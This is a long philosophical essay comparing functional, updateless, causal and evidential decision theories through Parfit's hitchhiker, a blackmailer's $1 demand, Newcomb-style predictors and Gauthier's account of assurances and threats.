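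Each of those 99 payments is an unlucky case, and anyone who judges by outcome is right that the passenger wasted $1,000. She cannot follow the policy "pay only the drivers who can read", because she cannot tell which drivers those are. The $999,000 in the table is already adjusted for the fares she wastes.

Defenders of paying might compare the fare to an insurance premium. A household that pays for fire insurance for forty years and never has a fire usually hasn't made a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because the household pays while a fire is still possible, whereas the passenger pays after the danger is over, whichever driver she had. Someone who thinks she should refuse to pay will say this difference is decisive.

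The passenger's policy also affects what she can infer from reaching town. Every payer reaches town, so a payer who has arrived should still think that her driver could read with probability r. A refuser reaches town only with a driver who cannot read. If she is sure that she is a refuser, she can infer that her driver could not read, and she will conclude that she loses nothing by refusing. She is right about this ride, but her policy hurts her when a driver who can read finds her, and in those cases she never reaches town.

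### What the passenger might know about the driver

Suppose instead that the passenger can tell the two kinds of driver apart, because non-reading drivers wear a badge. Her situations are now distinguishable, and she can have a different rule for each. The best policy is to pay drivers who can read and refuse those who cannot, which is worth

r × $999,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000

or $999,990 when r is 0.01. So judging policies beforehand does not commit anyone to paying a driver she knows to be a non-reader. Refusing him costs her nothing elsewhere, as long as reading drivers care only about how she treats drivers like themselves.

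The badge has to be reliable. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drivers can read, and 5 of these wear the badge anyway to see how people behave when they think nobody is checking. Then 905 drivers wear the badge, and 5 of them will leave behind anyone who would refuse to pay a driver with a badge. Paying all 905 wastes $900,000 on the non-readers but gains 5 × $999,000 = $4,995,000 from the disguised readers, so the passenger should still pay. The break-even share of readers is again one in a thousand, now measured among the drivers who wear the badge.

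The result also depends on how generous the non-reading drivers are. Suppose they rescue only a fraction g of the people they find, regardless of whether those people would pay. Then the two policies are worth

Always pay: [r + (1 − r)g] × $999,000

Never pay: (1 − r)g × $1,000,000

and paying is better when r > g/(999 + g). If non-reading drivers rescue everyone, g is 1 and the threshold is 0.001 as before. If they rescue half the people they find, it drops to about 0.0005. If they rescue nobody, paying is better however rare the reading drivers are, provided there are some. The meaner the non-reading drivers, the stronger the case for paying, because a payer wastes fewer fares on them while a lift from a reading driver is worth as much as ever.

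### A driver who names his price

The fare is $1,000 in all these calculations, but one critic of FDT describes a driver who sets the fare himself and is too decent to leave anyone to die. This creates a problem for passengers who pay.

The driver, Derek, finds a man, Will, dying of thirst beside an empty road. The detour to save him would cost Derek $5, but Derek values saving a life and the reputation it would earn him at $6 in total. He would therefore gain $1 even if Will paid nothing. Will values his life at $1,000,000 and keeping his word at $200. Derek knows both values and which decision theory Will follows, and he names a take-it-or-leave-it price. Will does not know how Derek chose the price, and believes he is in Parfit's original case, where the driver abandons anyone who would not pay.

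If Will follows CDT, Derek can get at most $199.99 from him, because once in town Will pays only what keeping his word is worth to him. If Will follows FDT, he also weighs the payment against his life, so Derek can ask for $1,000,199.99.

| Will's theory | Price | Derek's gain | Will's gain, including $200 for keeping his word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $199.99 | $200.99 | $1,000,000.01 |
| FDT | $1,000,199.99 | $1,000,200.99 | $0.01 |

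The two gains have the same total in each row, but when Will follows FDT, Derek gets nearly all of it. The critic adds that if Will could choose a theory in advance, knowing what was coming, he should choose CDT even by FDT's standards.

One reader replied that Will should adopt a policy of never paying. Derek would foresee this, and because he prefers rescuing Will for free to not rescuing him, he would drive Will to town for nothing. A promise to pay nothing is easy to keep, so Will would gain $1,000,200 in all. This answers the point about choosing a theory in advance, since if Will knew what was coming, he could do better than either row of the table. But it does not help the Will in the story, because he does not know how Derek sets prices and, as far as he can tell, refusing means death.

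Another reply was that one can also design a driver who disadvantages CDT agents. If Derek is a misanthrope who counts saving Will as a $195 loss instead of a $6 gain, he needs at least $200 to cover that loss and the $5 detour. A causal decision theorist will not pay that much, so Derek leaves Will to die if Will follows CDT, but rescues him if he follows functional decision theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues more generally that once a problem is allowed to deceive the agent, or a predictor's model of the agent, every case that hurts one theory has a mirror image that hurts its rival.

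The critic answers that decent drivers are more realistic than misanthropic ones, and that people who set prices often know more than the people who pay them. This answer is reasonable, because two cases can be mirror images without being equally common.

But a passenger who judges policies beforehand can take this into account. She observes the price, so her policy can limit what she will pay. Suppose that every driver can detect her limit and charges exactly that much, and that nine in ten drivers would make the trip for nothing while the tenth would require at least $1,000. A limit of $0 is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. A limit of $1,000 is worth $999,000, and a limit of $1,000,000 is worth nothing. She should therefore pay up to $1,000 and refuse anything more.

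Will overpays because he is wrongly certain that Derek would abandon him if he were going to refuse. The case is therefore a good reason not to copy the hitchhiker's answer when the driver is unlike Parfit's. It is a weaker objection to the view that one should judge policies beforehand, since that view does not guarantee good results for someone with badly mistaken beliefs.

Under CDT, Will gets such a low price because Derek cannot rely on him to pay more. If Will could sign an enforceable contract in the desert, he would agree to a price of about a million dollars under CDT too. The critic concedes this but adds that an American court would probably throw the contract out. In Parfit's original case, the driver cannot rely on the causal decision theorist either, and she dies as a result.

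### Does a face depend on a decision?

Someone might accept that paying is the best policy and still doubt that FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, recommends paying. FDT favours one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has built a model of the agent's procedure, which a driver who looks at faces has not done. One reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that a functional decision theorist would therefore not pay a human driver, because however accurate he is, he only observes expressions that correlate with her decision.

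This objection has a basis in the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it, which they distinguish from mere correlation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Functional decision theorists ignore such correlations, which is why they smoke in the lesion case. Bentham's Bulldog applies the same point to Newcomb's problem, arguing that a functional decision theorist should take both boxes if the predictor bases her forecast on whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed.

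If people with square jaws nearly always paid for lifts and other people nearly never did, a driver who chose his passengers by their jaws might be right 99% of the time. But a passenger's jaw would be the same shape whatever her decision procedure returned, so a passenger who follows FDT would keep her $1,000.

Ekman, however, looks at signs of what the passenger expects to do, not at jaws. She forms that expectation in the desert by thinking through what she will decide in town. In effect, she runs the decision procedure she will use in town, or a rough version of it, in advance. If it returned "refuse", she would expect to refuse and her face would show it.

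In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a scribe watches a calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it displays. She does no arithmetic, yet what she writes depends on the sum. A driver who reads faces could be like the scribe, because the passenger models her own decision and he reads the result from her face.

This is a good reply for a passenger who knows herself well. It is less convincing for ordinary people, who often sincerely expect to do something and then don't. If a passenger's confidence that she will pay comes only from a flattering view of her own character, her face reveals that view and little about what her procedure returns. Another comment on the same post raises a related problem. A functional decision theorist would pay $50 for a temporary false belief that she was going to give the driver $100. The driver would see an honest face, and she would keep the $100 when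 the belief wore off.

So a functional decision theorist has to ask how the driver makes his forecast as well as how accurate it is. Bentham's Bulldog thinks she often cannot get an answer, because even a good predictor is unlikely to run exactly her procedure. She must then ask what a slightly different procedure would return in the impossible case where hers returned something else, and he thinks there is no fact of the matter about that.

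Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why Yudkowsky and Soares need an impossible supposition. The passenger could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays. Such agents exist, so this is possible, and it no longer matters whether the driver runs her procedure. Schwarz does not think this change would make FDT correct, and he regards several of its recommendations as insane. In the case of the driver who looks at jaws, the change would also leave open whether the passenger would have a square jaw if she were the kind of agent who pays.

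### One act or a whole policy

FDT as written also differs from UDT in how much the agent imagines changing. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give, she chooses the act a that maximizes

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here E is expected value, V is the value of the outcome, P is her probabilities, G is her map of what depends on what, and x is her observation. The *do* means she sets the output of her procedure to a and lets everything that depends on it change accordingly. When the hitchhiker is in town, x is "I am in town", so she varies only her response to that observation. What she thinks and says in the desert is a response to a different observation, so it changes only if her map links the two responses. An updateless agent varies her responses to both observations together.

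*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game in which this matters. Someone makes an exact copy of an agent, assigns one of the pair at random to be a guard and the other to be an inmate, and tells each of them their role. Each then has to cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. The payoffs are:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
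| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

A guard who follows FDT as written varies only the response to "I am a guard" and treats the inmate's choice as fixed. Defecting then earns the guard 2 more if the inmate cooperates and 4 more if the inmate defects. Defecting is also better for the inmate whatever the guard does, so both defect and end up with 0 and −1. An updateless agent instead evaluates policies as if it had not yet learned its role and was equally likely to be either. Cooperating in both roles is worth (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, defecting in both is worth −0.5, and cooperating in only one is worth 0.5, so the agent cooperates in both. Wei Dai had already corrected much the same fault in his first version of UDT.

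Yudkowsky and Soares can correct the fault just as easily. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent compares policies, but use the simpler formula because the choice makes no difference to the problems in their paper. When a reader of *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* pointed out the footnote, the author agreed that comparing policies seems to solve the problem.

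Comparing policies also removes part of the difficulty about faces. A hitchhiker's policy can cover both paying in town and how she thinks about the question in the desert, and the driver can see the result. But she still has to decide what P(s | π) means, and people who agree that she should judge policies beforehand can disagree about that. If she counts only what depends on her policy, she will refuse to pay the driver who looks at jaws, just as she would under FDT. If she treats her policy as evidence, as an updateless version of EDT would, she will pay him, because being a payer would make it likely that she had a square jaw. On the standard reading of EDT, the same reasoning would have her give up smoking in the lesion case.

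## Judging a choice by what is known when it is made

A passenger who pays at the cash machine pays for the sake of a case she knows she isn't in. She can see that she is in town, and nothing she does now can put her back in the desert. Causal and evidential decision theorists both hold that a case the agent has ruled out gives her no reason to act. Greene (2013) describes this in *Rationality and Success* as the standard approach, on which agents must give priority to the perspective of the time of decision.

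An agent who evaluates an act at the time of choice weights each state s by P(s | o), its probability given her observation o. If o rules out s, that weight is zero, so what the act would have achieved in s does not affect the act's value. An evidential decision theorist also conditions on the act, but this cannot raise a probability that is already zero. The formula for judging policies used P(s | π), which does not condition on o, so the desert kept its full weight even after the passenger had left it.

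In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in which it seems obvious that an agent should use what he has learned. Someone used to think that he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. If he went by his earlier beliefs, he would order avocado, which would be silly. Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory in the comments on MacAskill's essay, replies that a policy can assign one order to "I like avocado" and another to "I like hummus". The best policy beforehand was to order whichever he turned out to like. Demski is right, so both views recommend hummus. For an agent who forgets nothing, the two views recommend different choices only when somebody has reacted to her policy before she acts.

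### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's main argument concerns an agent who knows which state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring. According to his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, she should choose the act that brings the most utility. Expected utility is a method for handling uncertainty, and she has none, so she can just take the best outcome. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must allow this.

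Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) do not judge a choice only by what the agent knows when making it. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent who sees that both boxes are full can take both for $1,001,000, but a functional decision theorist takes only the box with $1,000,000. In MacAskill's example, Bomb, a functional decision theorist knowingly sets off a bomb to save $100.

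One can accept Guaranteed Payoffs without accepting CDT. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, box B is opaque, so the agent does not know what is in it and the principle does not apply. An evidential decision theorist can therefore take one box in that problem and still accept the principle.

MacAskill gives two answers to the objection that nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world. The first is that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and the second is that a similar principle would cover agents who are nearly certain. The second answer needs more care than he gives it, because a principle about near-certainty has to take account of the stakes. For example, a homeowner who is 99.9% sure that her house won't burn down may still be right to insure it.

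A causal decision theorist at the cash machine would refuse to pay whatever the stakes. If she is in town, paying costs her $1,000, and if she is still in the desert and hallucinating, paying does not help her. An evidential decision theorist would refuse only if she were very sure she was in town. Suppose the driver is 99% accurate and 1 in 50,000 of the people left behind hallucinate a cash machine. A refuser who seems to see a cash machine then has about a 0.2% chance of still being in the desert. If her life is worth $1,000,000, learning that she is a refuser would be about $2,000 worse than learning that she is a payer, before counting the fare. So she would pay the $1,000.

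Demski rejects the way MacAskill sets up the problem. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind some way of putting agents into it, which he calls the *construction*, and should evaluate agents by how well they do in the whole construction. The story of the transparent boxes includes a predictor who might have left box B empty, so Demski thinks he can insist on counting that possibility too.

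Schwarz, replying to readers of his critique of FDT, takes the opposite view, that how a situation arose is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. Demski has a point, because there would be no puzzle without the predictor's history. But a causal decision theorist can accept all of that history and still ask why a possibility that did not come about should affect what she does now. That history explains how she might have ended up in a different situation, but she needs a separate argument for acting as if she still might.

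### One dollar to a blackmailer

Schwarz's best-known example against FDT involves blackmail. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He chooses his victims by predicting who will pay, and his predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible. The agent is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing to pay would not help her discourage future blackmailers.

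When the victim chooses, she knows that the blackmailer has approached her and will carry out his threat. Paying would cost her $1 and keep her secret, while refusing would ruin her. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who would refuse seldom hear from the blackmailer. Schwarz calls refusing insane. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", he writes, and she cannot choose it.

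Whether refusal is the best policy depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that he approaches exactly the people he expects to pay. If he is right 99% of the time, he wrongly approaches 1 refuser in 100, so on average refusing costs $10,000 and paying costs 99 cents. An updateless agent would therefore pay him, as Schwarz would. Refusal becomes the better policy only when he makes fewer than about one mistake in a million.

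A reader made this point to Schwarz in 2022, arguing that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that it depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but replied that some blackmailers are reliable enough for his example to work. He is right. If the blackmailer makes one mistake in 10 million, then one of 10 million refusers loses $1,000,000 and the rest lose nothing, whereas almost all of 10 million payers lose a dollar each, for a total of almost $10,000,000.

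So refusing saves about 90 cents per person on average, but someone must be ruined as a result. Defenders of the policy will say that the average already includes this unlucky case. But the person facing ruin knows that hers is the unlucky case, at least if she is sure she will refuse, and she could still avoid ruin by paying a dollar. Schwarz's judgment that she should pay seems very hard to reject, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other would accept.

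### Thirty years after waking

The ruined refuser is in trouble only because the blackmailer made a very rare mistake, which might be why the case seems so strange. The policy's advice looks just as bad in an example from Bentham's Bulldog, where the predictor has made no mistake.

Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper to find out whether they would painfully cut off one of their own legs, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. He is right 99.9% of the time, and he wakes only those he expects to do it. Waking benefits a sleeper far more than losing a leg harms them.

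Suppose waking is worth 100 and losing a leg subtracts 10. A policy of cutting off the leg is worth 0.999 × (100 − 10), or about 90, and a policy of keeping it is worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Cutting is far better when judged beforehand.

Suppose a woman woke up thirty years ago and knows that she is awake. If she cuts off her leg, she will lose it and suffer terribly. Her choice has no effect on the predictor's decision to wake her. Bentham's Bulldog argues that cutting off her leg can't make her more likely to be awake, since the probability that she is awake is already 100%.

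The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker: the agent has already received a benefit and can still avoid the loss that goes with it. But here nobody receives what she gives up. Yudkowsky stipulated that his hitchhiker feels no gratitude and doesn't care about keeping her word, but readers may find it hard to ignore gratitude and promises when they imagine being rescued. No one would feel that they owed it to a predictor to saw off a leg he has no use for. This makes the leg case a better test than the hitchhiker of whether a past benefit is, by itself, a reason to accept a loss now. Someone who finds it obvious that the hitchhiker should pay and that the woman should keep her leg has to explain the difference or give up one of the two judgments.

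A functional decision theorist will answer that nearly all the people who would keep their legs are still asleep. This is true, and the woman can agree. It explains why she might have wished, before she fell asleep, to be someone who would cut off her leg, but she still has to decide what to do with the leg now.

Another common answer is that she might be the predictor's simulation, in which case her decision settles whether the real woman wakes. On this view, cases she has ruled out don't matter, but she has not ruled this one out. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, and the woman knows that she is conscious. He adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care whether somebody else woke up.

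The first reply needs a little more argument. If the woman reasons from her own consciousness and the simulation cannot, the simulation may be a poor guide to what she will do. If the simulation goes through the same reasoning, it will wrongly conclude that it is conscious. The second reply is better, but it works only if the agent is selfish in the sense that, if she were the simulation, she would not care about the original woman. In any case, the answer doesn't help with a predictor who doesn't simulate anyone, such as a driver who looks at faces.

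### Earlier and later selves

Why should an agent's present knowledge take priority over her earlier judgment? The passenger's judgment in the desert was also her own, and she had more at stake when she made it. The philosopher Brian Hedden's theory of rationality gives the earlier judgment no special standing.

Hedden calls this view *time-slice rationality*, where a time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, a critical review of Hedden's book on the subject, identifies two central claims. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that every requirement of rationality concerns how the agent is at a single time. The second, *Impartiality*, is that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times affect what is rational for her now only in the way that her beliefs about other people's attitudes do. As Hedden summarises it, a person's earlier and later selves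 are related much as two different people are for purposes of rational evaluation.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, reaches this view partly by asking what an agent's options are. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but it makes no sense to say that anyone ought to bring it about. We therefore need to know what counts as an option before we rank options. Hedden argues that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and that two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He concludes that an agent's options are only the decisions she can make now.

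On this account, the woman with the leg cannot choose to have been woken, and the blackmailer's victim cannot choose to have been left alone. Even in the desert, the passenger can only decide to pay later, because paying in town is not yet one of her options. That decision is of little use if she expects to change her mind when she gets there.

Hedden then considers agents whose decisions over time add up to something they would never have chosen. He adapts an example of Parfit's about a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. The nobleman will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that gives $50,000 of it to the left, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to the right. At either age he would prefer making neither gift to making both, since they would cancel out. But at 20 he prefers giving to the left, regardless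 of what he will do later, and at 60 he prefers giving to the right, regardless of what he did earlier. So he makes both gifts and wastes the whole inheritance.

Philosophers have often called preferences irrational for leading to losses like this one, though Hedden notes that they are reluctant to do so when a person's preferences simply change over time. He thinks the loss alone never shows that the preferences are irrational. If the young man cannot control what the old man will do, each of them makes the best decision open to him. They are like two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who would both be better off if neither confessed. We don't usually call the pair of prisoners irrational, and Hedden thinks we should not call the pair of noblemen irrational either.

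Preferences can still be irrational on this view. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple may pay 10 cents for each of three swaps and finish with the pies she started with, 30 cents poorer. Hedden thinks her preferences may well be irrational because they could not all be supported by reasons, not because they cost her 30 cents.

Unlike the nobleman, whose two selves want different things, the passenger wants the same things in the desert and in town. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* extends Hedden's view to cases like hers, in which the two selves differ only in what they know. An updateless theorist may say that paying belongs to the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that this policy makes the most only by the standards of someone who does not yet know how things turned out. The passenger in town does know, and insisting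 that she use the earlier standard assumes the point in dispute.

DiGiovanni also answers a question from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the desert, Carlsmith would gladly set up a device that would blow off his arm in town unless he paid, so he asks why he shouldn't skip the device and just pay. DiGiovanni asks us to imagine that the passenger's mother, who cares about the passenger's survival as much as the passenger does, meets the passenger and the driver in town. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't just burn it, because her child is already safe and burning the money would achieve nothing.

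The comparison helps because the mother clearly shares the passenger's goal and has no reason to burn the money. It will persuade only those who accept that the passenger in town has the same relation to her earlier self as her mother has. A functional decision theorist would point out that the driver never predicted what the mother would do. If he had rescued the passenger only because he foresaw that her mother would burn $5, the theorist would want the mother to burn it.

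Time-slice rationality is controversial for other reasons. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski argues that some norms govern processes that take time, such as reasoning. Hedden answers in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that any such norms would at most derive from more basic norms about single times. One can refuse to pay the driver without taking a side in this dispute, because MacAskill's principle applies to a person who knows her situation, whether she is treated as a single time-slice or as someone who persists over time.

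### Keeping the fare

When the passenger reaches town, she may not know whether her driver could read her. Either way, he has already rescued her and paying would cost her $1,000, so if she judges the choice by what she knows then, she can ignore which kind of driver she had and how common each kind is. A causal or evidential decision theorist who knows she is in town therefore refuses to pay even if every driver can read her, whereas an updateless passenger pays when more than one driver in a thousand can.

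Guaranteed Payoffs applies only when the agent is certain about the state of the world, so it does not cover a passenger who is unsure which driver she had. But her uncertainty doesn't change what she gains or loses by paying. Anyone who accepts the principle for a passenger who knows which driver she had should therefore accept the same conclusion for one who doesn't.

If the driver can predict what she would do in town, she probably won't get there. Those who think she should keep the fare don't see this as a refutation, because they find no mistake in any of her decisions, taken one at a time. In the desert, she would promise to pay, sign a contract, or hand over her watch as security. If none of these satisfies the driver, she has nothing else to offer, and he leaves. She dies because he foresaw that she would not pay in town, though she never got to make that decision. Bentham's Bulldog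 says that when people are directly rewarded for being irrational, it is no surprise if the irrational ones do better.

Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that the driver rewards irrationality. He cares whether his passengers will pay him, as any driver might, and not how they reason. This makes the hitchhiker's death more troubling than if she had been killed by someone who hates causal decision theorists. But it does not show that she had a better option in the desert than the ones she considered, or that paying in town would gain her anything.

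### What the critics concede

Critics of FDT accept most of the facts its defenders cite against them. Schwarz grants that a blackmailer will less often approach agents he knows to follow FDT, and even that purely selfish people in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed it. Bentham's Bulldog grants that it is "timelessly better" not to give in to a blackmailer who demands $100 and approaches only those he expects to pay. Both still think that a person who has already received the demand should pay. MacAskill likewise distinguishes the best sort of person to be from the right act.

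Someone who judges each choice by what is known when it is made can still endorse contracts. Hedden holds that a rational agent will bind her later self if she knows she can. Signing a contract in the desert causes the driver to rescue her, so it is the best act available at the time. Once she has signed, she will be penalized if she refuses to pay in town, so paying is the best act there too. The causal decision theorist wants the contract in the desert because she would not pay without it.

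DiGiovanni goes further and agrees that it might be reasonable, before the event, to convince oneself that updatelessness is true. But he worries that people mistake intentions for commitments. Someone who intends in the desert to pay, but can still refuse in town, has not committed herself. If her intention did not help her get the lift, then by honouring it she pays as if she had made a commitment, without having had the benefit of one.

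Schwarz suggests that one could also get the benefits by changing what an agent cares about instead of how she decides. A proud woman who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer will refuse to pay under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. A passenger who valued keeping her word at more than $1,000 would pay the driver under CDT, so he would rescue her. Schwarz says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares about what happens to others.

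This is probably how most real people manage to be trustworthy. But it doesn't help Yudkowsky's hitchhiker, who by stipulation cares only about herself. One of Schwarz's readers complains that the suggestion fails to separate an agent's goals from her strategy for achieving them. The complaint is fair if the aim is to find the best strategy for given goals, but Schwarz offers the suggestion mainly to explain why evolution need not have favoured FDT.

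The view remains consistent despite these concessions, since someone can reason well at every step and still suffer because of how others respond. But the concessions weaken one of its arguments. MacAskill's claim that FDT does badly at securing utility, however one makes that standard precise, is too strong. Among people who have already received the $1 demand, those who pay do far better. Among everyone the blackmailer might have approached, refusers do slightly better on average if he is accurate enough. Schwarz recognises this, and says only that the first comparison seems to him the more adequate test. He favours the theory that gives better results across many decision problems, however those problems came about, and admits that he cannot prove this is the right standard.

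He also doubts that FDT always wins by the second. In his example *Procreation*, a man wonders whether to have children, knowing they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, and he is miserable. A causal decision theorist in his place has no children and lives happily.

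One reader objects that the comparison is unfair because the two men do not face the same possible outcomes. The causal decision theorist enjoys his life, but he would never have been born if his father had followed CDT when facing the same choice. Schwarz can reply that the son does exist, whatever theory his father followed, and has only his own decision to make. Unlike the passenger, the son cannot even say that he would have wanted to bind himself beforehand, because he did not exist before his father decided.

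## Separating a good policy from a rational act

MacAskill distinguishes the best sort of person to be from the right act, which may let us agree with both sides. Perhaps the hitchhiker should want to be someone who pays, but should keep her $1,000 once she reaches town. These answer two different questions, and both could be correct.

### Rational irrationality

The idea is usually called "rational irrationality", Parfit's phrase from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose the passenger has a pill in the desert that will convince her, for one day, that she has good reason to pay for lifts. If she takes it, the driver will see that she means to pay and will rescue her. Taking the pill is rational because it has the best results. In town, still under its influence, she pays, which is irrational by the standard she used in the desert.

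Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, sets out this position in detail to attack it, and says that the objector who holds it might be Parfit. The passenger could reason perfectly, and the driver would leave her behind because of it, so the objector's point differs from the familiar one that people who reason badly do better with rules of thumb. The objector compares the passenger to a man who may be happier for believing that his novels are good, though the belief doesn't make them any better. She may benefit in the same way from believing that she has reason to pay when she has none.

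Recent critics apply the distinction to FDT. Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theories are about which choices are sensible, not which dispositions are worth having or how one should program an AI. A reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* makes the point more gently, saying that CDT identifies the most rational act in a given situation, while FDT and UDT identify the most rational algorithm across all situations. On this view, Newcomb's problem looks paradoxical because a rational algorithm produces an irrational act. The reader adds that "useful" might be a better word than "rational" for the algorithm.

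The two questions seem to be different. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, points out that someone choosing a theory to program into an AI could dismiss a problem because the system would never face it, but that this is no reason to dismiss the problem when assessing a theory of ideal rationality. Yet Barnett goes on to defend a theory that evaluates policies, and offers it as an account of rationality, not as advice to programmers. Yudkowsky and Soares do the same with FDT. The claim that FDT answers only the design question therefore comes from its critics, and its defenders need not accept it.

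On the two-questions view, the defenders of paying are right about everything except what the passenger should do once she is in town. She has only one decision to make there, and on this view she should keep the money, so the view is not a compromise about what to do.

### What is left of the word "rational"

If the passenger should wish she were not rational, one may wonder why she should care about being rational. Another reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* does not understand why people who do not want to die in a desert prefer the algorithm that leaves them there.

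In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) thinks that even a good decision rule will sometimes fail to recommend its own use. An agent may know that a coin landed heads, but also know that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. She would now prefer her later self to bet on heads anyway. Or she may expect to stop caring about other people's happiness and care only about money. In cases like these, she can want her later self not to follow the rule, even though she finds no fault in it.

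The passenger has no such explanation. In town she remembers everything, wants what she wanted in the desert, and does what she judges best. If she nonetheless had reason in the desert to wish that she would act differently in town, her theory is harder to defend.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offer another excuse, which Meacham discusses. They blame such losses on the agent's inability to *bind* herself, or commit irrevocably to a course of action. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on) and offers them all to Eve, one by one, within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Accepting any one piece can't change whether she accepts infinitely many, so she does better to accept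 each piece whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece, or nearly 1 by binding herself to stop after the first hundred.

Eve's case produces this result without a predictor or a lapse of memory, but it requires infinitely many choices. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying that Eve would be fine in some other situation. That would be a good defence if no decision rule could do better without binding, but some rules can. He therefore counts the loss against her rule, but allows that it might still be the best overall.

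This seems about right, and it applies to the passenger too. "Rational" can still mean choosing the best act available at the time, and Gauthier himself finds no formal inconsistency in that usage. But anyone who uses the word that way has to give up the idea that someone who always acts on her best reasons can expect to do as well as she could have done.

### The retiring farmer

Gauthier wants to keep that thought. In an example he adapts from Hume, a farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's the week after. Both do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help only if she expects help in return, and she is a good judge of sincerity. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida and does not care about her. Once his own crops are in, helping her takes work and gains him nothing, so he is in the same position as the passenger at the cash machine.

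Gauthier proposes to judge ways of deliberating before judging acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. For example, a farmer may get his neighbour's help with his harvest only if he can sincerely assure her that he will help her in return. He cannot give that assurance if he will reconsider everything after his harvest, but he can if he will keep his word.

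Gauthier's rule is to honour an assurance if and only if, when the time comes, one expects to be better off honouring it than if one had given no assurance. Suppose the farmer offers $100 for something that the owner would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to the farmer, he should pay what he offered, because he still does better than with no deal. But if he promises to meet someone, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, he may break the promise. By this rule, a passenger who sincerely assured the driver that she would pay should do so, since without the assurance she would be dead.

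Gauthier also applies his view to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 in your bank account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thinks drinking could not be rational, but Gauthier thinks it is. He points out that it would be rational to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin through a tube in your mouth, if that was what it took to convince the scholar. Deciding to drink gets you the same million and lets you sleep more comfortably.

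But the man who has only made up his mind still has a decision to make in the morning, unlike the man on the couch. Gauthier calls it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink. Someone who accepts rational irrationality can agree and still think it irrational to drink.

### When a plan has served its purpose

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers a person who values both pleasant dinners and productive work afterwards, and who commits herself in advance to a rule for resisting temptation. He finds it puzzling how following such a rule can be rational. Even so, her rule might give her a reason to act more easily than the passenger's assurance would, because at dinner the rule can still help her have a productive evening, whereas the assurance has already achieved everything it was for.

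Gauthier answers that her reason to pay comes from her reason to give the assurance. His treatment of threats makes this harder to accept. Suppose the farmer and his neighbour share the upkeep of a lane, and she proposes to stop contributing. He threatens to let the lane fall into ruin, which would be worse for both of them than if he maintained it alone. If she ignores him, carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so by Gauthier's rule he should not carry it out. Gauthier had defended deterrent threats in earlier papers, but he changed his mind because someone whose threat has failed knows that making it was a mistake, and would have to ignore this to carry out the threat.

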